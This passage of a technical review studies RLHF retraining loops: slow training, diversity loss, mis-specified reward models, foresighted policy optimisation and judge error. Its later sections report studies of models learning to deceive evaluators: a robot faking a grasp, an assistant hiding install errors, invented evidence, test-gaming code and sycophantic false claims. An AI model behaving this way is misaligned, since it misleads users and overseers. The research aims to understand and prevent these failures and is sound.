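The altered gold reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of rounds through the training prompts, one imperfect reward model did better than the unaltered gold reward model. The increase in true reward after the first round had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy (taken over both kinds of output) had the highest correlation, 0.94.

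These correlations come from only a few reward models, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is not a general rule. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true reward, because it was inaccurate.

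### Slow training and a true fixed point

These results concern how fast a policy improves, whereas performative stability concerns where the retraining loop ends. Developers may still mistake slow improvement for convergence, because when the policy hardly changes during a round, the new comparisons resemble the old ones and the refitted reward model hardly changes either.

In the example with B's corrected score, the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem gives B almost every time. The policy is still far from this solution, but more training steps would eventually improve it. In this case, the optimiser's gap adds to the shortfall bound. When B still has its wrong score of −1.0, the policy already solves the KL-penalised problem under the reward model's scores, so more optimisation would achieve nothing and only new information about B would help.

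Multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance, but this may not fix slow training. Razin and colleagues note that it amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples, and in preliminary experiments it didn't change their findings. It also changes the optimal policy, since doubling every score gap has the same effect on that policy as halving $\beta$.

Razin and colleagues also caution that language models rarely give a single response with near certainty, so they doubt that near-deterministic policies are a common cause of slow RLHF. But reward variance can be low even without determinism, because a policy may word the same answer in thousands of ways that all get nearly the same score.

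### How much diversity models lose

Measurements show that models' outputs often become less varied after preference training. Slocum and colleagues trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories were well written, but the model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, restored some variety but also produced garbled text.

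Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how output diversity changed at each stage of post-training. They used Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers released intermediate versions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning, using the average distance between their numerical representations. Olmo 3's "Think" models learn to reason at length before answering, its "Instruct" models answer directly, and its "RL-Zero" models skip the first two stages of post-training.

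| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on example responses | −62% | −38% | none |
| DPO | −4% | −23% | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% | −7% |
| Diversity that remains | 38% | 34% | 93% |

By another measure, the 16 responses contained about 3.4 distinct meanings before training and 1.8 after. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the number fell to 1.3. The wording did not become more uniform in the same way, and on open-ended tasks it became more varied while the meanings converged. Judges are then comparing differently worded responses that mean much the same thing.

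The table is only partial evidence that preference training narrows models. In the Think models, supervised training on responses from just two other models caused nearly all the loss of diversity before DPO. DPO reduced diversity more in the Instruct models, which were more diverse when it began. On three mathematics and coding tasks, it slightly increased diversity in the Think models. The reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty and rewarded answers that a program could check, so it was not RLHF with a learned reward model. None of these models went through the repeated retraining loop.

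Some diversity is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes, and there are more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from real narrowing by measuring diversity among correct answers only. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on a test of following exact instructions, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another.

Quality often rose as diversity fell. In creative writing, the number of distinct meanings dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all their diversity in this task but won only about half of their comparisons. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems on the first attempt, and the Think model solved 93%.

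Narrowing is a disadvantage when developers need several different attempts. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 percentage points, but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because it had few errors left to correct and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because their answers had converged on the misconception.

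## Reward models too simple to represent the true reward

Labels on nearly identical outputs show how good that kind of output is, but little about which changes would improve it. This is especially a problem when no reward model in the class can match the true reward, because a reward model may then be exactly right about every output the policy produces and still direct the policy away from better ones. Gauthier and colleagues prove this for a very simple reward model, whose whole path one can follow by hand.

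### A linear reward model for a curved true reward

Suppose there is a single prompt, and each response is a point $y$ whose coordinates measure properties such as length or formality. The true reward has one peak, at $y^*$, and falls off in every direction:

$$U(y)=U_{\max}\,e^{-\tau\|y-y^*\|^2}$$

The reward model is linear, $r_w(y)=w\cdot y$. Its scores rise at a constant rate in the direction of $w$, so no choice of weights can reproduce a peak. For simplicity, judges report the true reward of each output instead of comparing pairs.

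The policy always gives a single output $y$ and is penalised by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ for its distance from the origin. Gauthier and colleagues derive this term from the KL penalty. If the reference policy is a standard normal distribution and the trained policy is a normal distribution with a tiny fixed variance, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance of the trained policy's centre from the origin, plus a constant.

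In each round, the policy moves to the output that maximises $w_t\cdot y-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$, which is $y_t=w_t/\beta$. The reward model then takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on that output:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\big(U(y_t)-w_t\cdot y_t\big)\,y_t$$

Gauthier and colleagues prove that this loop converges to an output worse than the best one on the line where it started, which is itself usually worse than the peak. (Their version also allows weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly in every round.) The proof begins by replacing the last $y_t$ in the update with $w_t/\beta$:

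$$w_{t+1}=\Big[1+\tfrac{\eta}{\beta}\big(U(y_t)-w_t\cdot y_t\big)\Big]\,w_t$$

The bracket is a single number, so retraining changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The policy's output points in the same direction as the weights, so it stays on the line through the origin that the initial weights happened to define.

Only the distance $r$ from the origin can change. On this line, the predicted reward is $w\cdot y=\beta r^2$, so $r$ grows when the true reward is above $\beta r^2$ and shrinks when the true reward is below it. Let $C$ be the distance at which the true reward on the line is highest. The proposition assumes that the true reward exceeds $\beta r^2$ at every distance up to $C$, so the policy is still moving outwards when it reaches $C$. Beyond $C$, the true reward falls while $\beta r^2$ rises, and the two meet exactly once, at a distance $r^*>C$. If the policy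 starts at a distance below $r^*$ and $\eta$ is small enough, $r$ increases in every round and converges to $r^*$.

### The loop in two dimensions

Suppose the true reward peaks at 10 at the point (2, 0), with $\tau=0.3$ and $\beta=0.2$, and the initial weights point 45 degrees away from the peak. The highest true reward on that line is 5.49, at a distance of 1.41. With $\eta=0.01$ and a policy that starts at a distance of 1, the loop proceeds as follows, where the slopes are the rates at which the predicted and true rewards change as the output moves outwards.

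| Round | Distance | Predicted reward | True reward | Predicted slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 5.21 | 0.20 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 0.49 | 5.45 | 0.31 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 1.13 | 4.16 | 0.48 | −2.40 |
| 6 | 2.98 | 1.77 | 2.64 | 0.60 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 3.17 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 0.63 | −2.30 |
| Limit | 3.22 | 2.07 | 2.07 | 0.64 | −2.24 |

From round 2 on, the reward model's error on the policy's output falls in every round, from 4.95 to zero, and the true reward falls with it. At the limit, the reward model is stable and also performatively optimal, since squared error can't be below zero. The best policy under the same penalty would produce an output near (1.94, 0), with a true reward of 9.99. After subtracting the penalties, the limiting policy scores 8.58 less than the best policy.

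The squared error depends only on the level of the reward at the policy's current output, but the policy's next move depends on the slope of the predicted reward. A linear reward model uses the same weights for both. In this loop, it can raise its prediction for an output only by making its weight vector longer, which also makes the slope steeper. The reward model predicts too low a reward for the output in every round, so each update pushes the policy further out, even after the true reward has begun to fall.

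At the limit, the reward model's predicted reward rises by 0.64 per unit of distance, which exactly balances the slope of the penalty, but the true reward falls by 2.24 per unit. The true reward there rises fastest in a direction 142 degrees from that of the weights.

A better starting direction helps little. If the initial weights point straight at the peak, the policy passes over it at $r=2$ and, with a small enough $\eta$, settles at $r=3.96$, where the true reward is 3.14. No other starting direction leads to a higher final true reward. The loop stops where the true reward equals $\beta r^2$, regardless of where the true reward is highest. In the 45-degree case, $\beta=2.74$ would make it stop at the best point on the line, but only by coincidence.

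The problem remains when judges make comparisons, if they always compare the policy's output with the same reference response. If that response lies at the origin and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the weight vector again changes only in length. The loop settles when the reward model correctly predicts how much better the policy's output is than the reference response. In the 45-degree case, this happens at a distance of 2.38, with a true reward of 4.15.

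### Level and slope in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train robots and other control systems know this difficulty well, because many of their methods use a "critic", a model that estimates the value of each action, to train a policy that always picks the same action in a given situation. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) explains that the update to such a policy uses only the critic's action-gradient, the slope of the estimated value as the action changes. But developers normally train critics to estimate the value itself, and *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) points out that this does not directly constrain the slope to be correct or even smooth.

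Some proposed fixes address the slope directly. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) includes the critic's action-gradient in its training objective. *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) estimates the slope from the critic's values at randomly perturbed actions instead of differentiating the critic.

### Learning the slope from varied outputs

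A linear reward model can learn the true reward's slope if the policy's outputs vary. Suppose the policy samples from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and the reward model has a constant as well as weights, $r(y)=w\cdot y+c$. The constant can account for the reward's level, so the weights can fit its slope.

Raanes, Stordal and Lorentzen (2023), in *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation*, explain what such a fit learns. Their subject is engineering problems, such as running an oil reservoir, where each evaluation requires a costly simulation. They use Stein's lemma, a result about normal distributions from 1972, to show that with unlimited samples the least-squares weights are

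$$w=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2I)}\big[\nabla U(y)\big]=\nabla_\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2I)}\big[U(y)\big]$$

The weights are therefore the average slope of the true reward over the samples. Moving the centre in this direction would raise the samples' average true reward fastest. A linear model cannot represent the peak, but it can give the direction of improvement from the policy's current position.

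The policy stops moving when $w=\beta\mu$. At that point the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[U]-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\mu\|^2$ is zero, so a stable point is now a stationary point of the true objective. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, the two-dimensional example has only one such point, where the policy is centred at (1.92, 0). The true reward is 9.98 at the centre but averages 8.68 over the samples, because many of them land away from the peak.

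Even a policy that starts from the bad stable point will reach this one if it moves in small steps and the developers refit the reward model after each step. The steps have to be small because the reward model's slope is right only near the current policy. If the policy starts at the origin and the developers train it to the optimum of the first fitted reward model, it ends up at a distance of 16, where the true reward is almost zero.

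The constant matters too, because without it the weights would have to account for the level as well as the slope. Comparisons between the policy's own outputs avoid this problem, since a constant does not affect them. When the outputs are close together, the Bradley–Terry probability is nearly linear in the score gap, so fitting these comparisons gives approximately the same slope. Comparisons with a fixed reference response lack this advantage if the policy's outputs barely vary.

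A more general version of this result is much older. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a restricted value model can give exactly the right policy gradient. Their theorem covers tasks with many steps, but the proof is short when the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives a single response. The gradient of its average true reward is

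$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[U(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)\big]$$

When least squares has converged on the policy's own outputs, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[(U-r_w)\nabla_w r_w]=0$, so the remaining errors are uncorrelated with the reward model's gradient in its parameters. Suppose the reward model is also "compatible" with the policy, meaning that $\nabla_w r_w=\nabla_\theta\log\pi$. Then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[(U-r_w)\nabla_\theta\log\pi]=0$. The errors cancel in every direction in which the policy can move, so replacing $U$ with $r_w$ leaves the policy gradient unchanged, even if $r_w$ is badly wrong on individual outputs.

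For a normal distribution with an adjustable mean $\mu$, a compatible reward model is linear in $y-\mu$, which agrees with the result from Stein's lemma. For a policy that picks among discrete options with a softmax over weighted features, the reward model is linear in those features minus their average under the policy. Sutton and colleagues stress that only the relative values of the options have to be right. They also prove that the gradient of the true reward goes to zero if the value model converges after each policy update and the update steps shrink towards zero, but not so fast that the policy stops moving too early.

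Language models meet these conditions only loosely. Their reward models are not compatible with their policies in this sense, and developers usually train a policy for many steps before refitting the reward model. A stationary point may also be only a local optimum, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will find a good response far from those the policy samples. The theorem also needs varied outputs, because as a policy's outputs become more alike, the labels again provide information about the level of the reward but almost none about its slope.

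### What a policy would do if it anticipated retraining

Gauthier and colleagues locate the fault in the policy's training objective. They treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, is the leader, and the refitted reward model, with parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$, is the follower. A leader that takes the response into account maximises $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, where $J$ is the KL-penalised score. By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

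$$\nabla F=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}$$

Standard RLHF trains each policy against a fixed reward model, so it follows only the first part. Gauthier and colleagues call the other part the parameter-steering term. It measures how a change in the policy alters the next reward model, and how the new model alters the scores of the policy's outputs.

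They also show that maximising $F$ amounts to ordinary policy training with a different reward for each output:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;\mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The influence vector $\mathcal I(x,y)$ is the rate at which the reward model's parameters would shift if the output $y$ had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the average score of the policy's outputs fastest. An output therefore gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's later scores.

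In the two-dimensional example, a complete refit makes the reward model right about whatever output the policy chooses. A policy that anticipates this in effect maximises the true objective, $U(y)-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$, rather than manipulating the reward model. At the bad stable point, the standard gradient is zero, but the steering term is (−0.80, −3.28), which points back towards the peak.

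The argument extends to any reward model that includes a free constant and is fitted by least squares to ratings of the policy's outputs. Its errors on those outputs average zero, so the average score equals the average true reward. If the reward model is fitted to comparisons instead, the two averages may differ, and a policy that anticipated retraining might then gain by making the next reward model overrate its outputs. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer a reward model this way. They claim only that foresight *can* improve alignment where standard RLHF fails.

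### Two accounts of alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of standard RLHF "alignment collapse". In their general description, the policy exploits responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. In an appendix, they describe a slightly different process, in which the reward model corrects each error only after the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model overrates.

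The stable point in their own proposition fits neither description. Without weight decay, the reward model's error on the policy's output there is exactly zero, so retraining has no overrating to reinforce, and the policy has stopped moving. With weight decay, the reward model slightly underrates the output. It never overrates the policy's outputs on the way to the stable point either, but the error in its slope gets worse. Retraining does reinforce that error, but checking the reward model's predictions on the policy's outputs would not reveal it.

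The proposition also helps interpret a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues in which outputs had 50 dimensions. Three affected the peak's location, and the other 47 were noise that always lowered the true reward. Under standard RLHF, the noise in the policy's outputs grew and the true reward fell. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the policy exploiting the noise dimensions, but in the proposition's idealised loop the ratio of noise to signal cannot change, so the noise would grow simply because the whole output moves further out. The proposition does not apply exactly to the simulation, because the simulated policy takes one gradient step per round instead of jumping to its optimum.

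### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an estimate of the steering term to the policy's objective. Computing the exact term would require inverting an enormous matrix, the reward model's second derivatives with respect to all its parameters. They replace this matrix with the identity and consider only how training on an output would change that output's own score. For squared error, the correction becomes

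$$-\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

Overrated outputs receive a penalty and underrated ones a bonus. Both are larger when the score is more sensitive to the parameters.

At the bad stable point in two dimensions, this correction is zero because the reward model predicts the output's reward correctly, but the correction's slope is not zero. With a coefficient of 0.1, which Gauthier and colleagues used in the 50-dimensional simulation, the slope is 1.03 times the exact steering term, so the approximation works well here.

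Developers don't know the $U$ in this formula, so a "lookahead" version uses the change in an output's score between two successive reward models, $r_{\phi_t}(x,y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$. If the last update lowered the score, the earlier model probably overrated the output.

This substitute fails at stable points, which are the ones that concern us here. The reward model has stopped changing there, so the lookahead correction and its slope are zero for every output. In the linear example the correction cannot help earlier either, because successive weights differ only in length and the correction keeps the policy on the same line. The correction can help only while the reward model is still changing, and only if those changes contain information about directions in which the policy could improve.

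### Experiments with small neural networks

Gauthier and colleagues tested the version of FPO that uses the true reward on a neural-network reward model. Outputs had ten dimensions, and the true reward again had a single peak of 10. The reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units each. In each of 4,000 rounds, it received five new labelled outputs and trained on the latest 50. The standard policy and the policy trained with FPO both moved towards the peak at first, but the standard policy then drifted away, while the FPO policy came close to the peak. The result held across five random seeds.

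Enlarging the reward model to two layers of 256 units largely prevented the collapse seen under the standard procedure. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of 50 did not reliably help, but keeping all labels let even the policy trained with the small reward model approach the peak.

The small network could therefore guide the policy well when it had enough data, so limited capacity was not the whole cause. With about 1,400 parameters and only 50 labels to fit at a time, it probably fit them easily. The policy's random variation also shrank from a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.001 during training, so late in the run the latest labels covered almost a single point. The full history contained outputs from the whole path, from which the network could learn how the true reward changes from place to place. This explanation fits the level-and-slope account, although the experiment did not measure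 slopes.

### The experiment with a language model

In their language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model. They also restricted the reward model by freezing an existing one and retraining only its last layer, so the score was a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt and was then trained on the highest-scoring one. FPO added its correction to the scores before this choice.

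They evaluated the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a blind judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the true reward, against standard RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO, against standard RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with access to the true reward, against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

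The 63.2% is hard to interpret because this version of FPO uses the true reward when choosing a response and standard RLHF does not. The "true reward" was also, up to a constant and within limits, the average per-token log-probability of a response under a frozen copy of the starting model, so it measured how typical the text was of that model rather than how truthful it was. The correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a stronger KL penalty would. Comparing with the starting model could have tested this, but the comparisons do not include it.

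The judge's instructions to punish confident false statements may also have favoured caution. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, the model trained with standard RLHF answered about 2%, while the one trained with access to the true reward said it couldn't provide that information.

Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because developers could use it in practice. Its advantage is small (one-sided p = 0.029, two-sided p ≈ 0.057). Each method was trained only once, so these p-values reflect variation between questions but not between training runs. The estimate used for the correction was fairly good. In 93% of cases, it matched the true reward on whether the reward model was overconfident. All three models scored about 49% on general knowledge questions.

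Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is a small proof of concept, with training run on a laptop. They also note that their derivation assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. In the ten-dimensional experiment, this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full-matrix correction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. But when the loss isn't convex, even the full formula may not describe how the reward model would respond to retraining.

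## Judges who approve of the wrong outputs

If judges consistently prefer a worse output, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly gives that output the higher score, and training makes the policy produce it more often. Full coverage, unlimited labels and an unrestricted reward model don't prevent this.

### Approval as true reward plus error

Let $V(x,y)$ be the judges' approval of a response, defined so that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(V(x,y_1)-V(x,y_2))$. The judges' error $b$ is whatever separates approval from true reward:

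$$V(x,y)=U(x,y)+b(x,y)$$

Where $b$ is positive, judges overrate the response. Only differences in $b$ between responses to the same prompt matter.

Under the ideal conditions just described, we can put $r=V$ into the formula for the trained policy:

$$\pi_V(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{U(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{b(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_U(y\mid x)\,e^{b(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_U$ is the policy that training on the true reward would produce. The judges' error therefore multiplies the weight of each response by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, an extra half point of error makes a response 148 times as likely relative to the others. The earlier bound on the shortfall becomes $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[b]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_U}[b]$, the amount by which judges overrate the trained policy's outputs more than the better policy's.

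Suppose a user asks a question about a long document, and the policy can give three kinds of answer. A careful answer is correct. A plain wrong answer offers little support for its mistake. A persuasive wrong answer supports its mistake with an invented quotation that judges rarely check.

| Answer | True reward $U$ | Judges' error $b$ | Approval $V$ | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 50% |
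| Plain wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45% |
| Persuasive wrong | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5% |

The reward model scores all three exactly as the judges do. The result then depends on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Careful | Persuasive wrong | Average approval | Average true reward | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 5% | 1.35 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | 73% | 12% | 1.84 | 1.46 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 21% | 2.05 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
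| 0.2 | 45% | 55% | 2.27 | 0.90 | 1.21 |
| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 2.47 | 0.13 | 2.07 |

Light training helps because it mostly removes the plain wrong answers. Stronger training replaces careful answers with persuasive wrong ones. Average approval rises all the way down the table, so developers who relied on these judges would think the policy was steadily improving.

Retraining with the same judges doesn't change any row. Their labels would look the same if they made no errors and the persuasive answer really were worth 2.5, so developers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the judges are wrong, however many comparisons they collect.

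### Random noise and shared error

Judges also make random mistakes, which are much less harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for them by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time, since people make some errors however large the difference between two options is.

Suppose the judges in the example had no shared error but answered at random 10% of the time. They would prefer the careful answer to the persuasive one in 84% of comparisons instead of 88%. A reward model trained without accounting for the noise would learn a gap of 1.68 points instead of 2. The careful answer would still score higher, and a developer who knew the noise rate could recover the full gap. Biases that differ between judges roughly cancel if some judges overrate what others underrate.

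When judges share an error, it shifts their average preference. The judges in the example prefer the persuasive wrong answer to the careful one 62% of the time, but judges who followed the true reward would prefer it 12% of the time. The standard error of the measured share is about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and about half a point with 10,000. Collecting more labels therefore makes the developers more certain of the 62% without moving it closer to 12%.

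Majority voting makes matters worse. If three judges vote independently and each has a 62% chance of picking the persuasive answer, that answer wins the majority 68% of the time. With 101 judges it wins about 99% of the time, and the labels no longer show that more than a third of the judges disagreed.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

In an early case, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing agents on human comparisons of short video clips. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

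The training procedure already retrained the reward model regularly, which helped in other tasks. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on the video game Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Judges shown new clips could see this behaviour and mark it down. But a new clip of the robot hand from the same camera still looked like a successful grasp. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

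Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of such cases. A judge sees some observations, forms a belief about what really happened, and compares outputs by their expected true reward under that belief. This expected reward is the judge's approval $V$. Lang and colleagues split the judge's error into an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

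$$E^+=\max(0,\,V-U),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\,U-V)$$

so that $b=E^+-E^-$. They then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest true reward. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average $E^+$ and wins more approval. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average $E^-$ but also a lower true reward, which means that it gives up something of real value to stop the judge from underrating it.

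Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. Under this assumption, if the policy with the highest approval does not have the highest true reward, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because average approval equals average true reward plus average $E^+$ minus average $E^-$. If a policy has more approval than the best policy but less true reward, its average $E^+$ must be higher or its average $E^-$ lower.

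One of their examples is an assistant that installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point. The CUDA installation succeeds half the time, earning 10 points if it works and losing 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, which loses another point if the installation fails, because people dislike hidden failures. The judge sees only the log. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the judge thinks it equally likely that the assistant never tried and that it hid a failure.

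| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Average true reward | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

A hidden failure has a true reward of −5, but the judge rates the silent log at −2. A failure that appears in the log gets −4, so the judge prefers the log that hides it. In a simulation with these values, RLHF produced the assistant that hides errors. Hiding errors wins more approval even from a fairly suspicious judge, unless the judge thinks a silent log has at least a five in six chance of concealing a failure.

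Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. In another example, successful installations leave no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging, which the judge dislikes reading. The trained assistant used detailed logging anyway when the simulated judge thought a silent log had only a 10% chance of meaning success, but skipped the installation when the judge put that chance at 90%.

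The error can disappear if judges learn how the policy behaves. A judge who knew that the assistant always tries to install CUDA would realise that the installation failed whenever the log is silent. Approval for hiding errors would fall to 3.0, below the 3.5 for honest logging, and the next round of training would correct the policy. Lang and colleagues show that average approval equals average true reward if the judge knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, though they call this case unrealistic. The harmful fixed point therefore depends on judges not revising their beliefs between rounds.

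### Judges with too little time

Judges can also have all the evidence but lack the time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks.

In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, who could consult the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The evaluation used 250 questions per task. Groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers for the reading task. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in a much larger set, averaging about 34 per problem.

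Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to human verdicts on this kind of argument, and once with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one evaluator's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

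| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all the extra approval came from a larger $b$. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One such program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, even though it failed the first test an evaluator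 wrote.

The evaluators were just as careful after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose much less, so reinforcement learning does not by itself make errors this hard to spot.

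These experiments used a single round of training, and their reward models did not predict the evaluators perfectly, so they do not exactly reproduce the stable case. But the last row of the table shows that, on the reading task, evaluators rejected most wrong answers before RLHF and approved about two-thirds of them afterwards. This suggests that a reward model refitted to the new verdicts would have learned that such answers are probably right. The new labels would have been worse than the old ones because training had moved the policy to outputs that these evaluators judge badly.

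### Sycophancy

Judges may also approve of an answer because they like what it says. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses, in hypothetical cases and in live conversations.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for immediate user satisfaction affects honesty. They used a simulated shop in which an assistant has product data that the customer can't see. When the data showed that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, the assistant said the product had it in 12% of cases before RLHF and 68% after. When the data didn't cover the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%. They also estimated the model's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the model had not become much more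 confused about the facts, but that its claims depended less on them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how judges' bias affects the policy's behaviour. When a prompt expresses a false belief, some possible responses agree with it and others correct it. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs, equal the average approval of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. A reward model fitted to unlimited data has the same gap in its scores. Lightly training the policy on these scores then increases agreement if the gap is positive and reduces it if the gap is negative.

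Stronger training, meaning a smaller $\beta$, can turn a fall in the share of agreeing responses into a rise. The share rises whenever the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones, and a smaller $\beta$ gives the highest scores more weight in this average. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% are unusually charming and score 3. Agreeing responses then score only 0.3 on average. If the reference policy agrees half the time, training with $\beta=2$ reduces agreement to 45%, but training with $\beta=0.5$ raises it to 85%.

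Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap is positive, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses led to more agreement as the number of responses grew, while on the rest it led to less. The judges' error therefore varies by question, and the same training makes a policy more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

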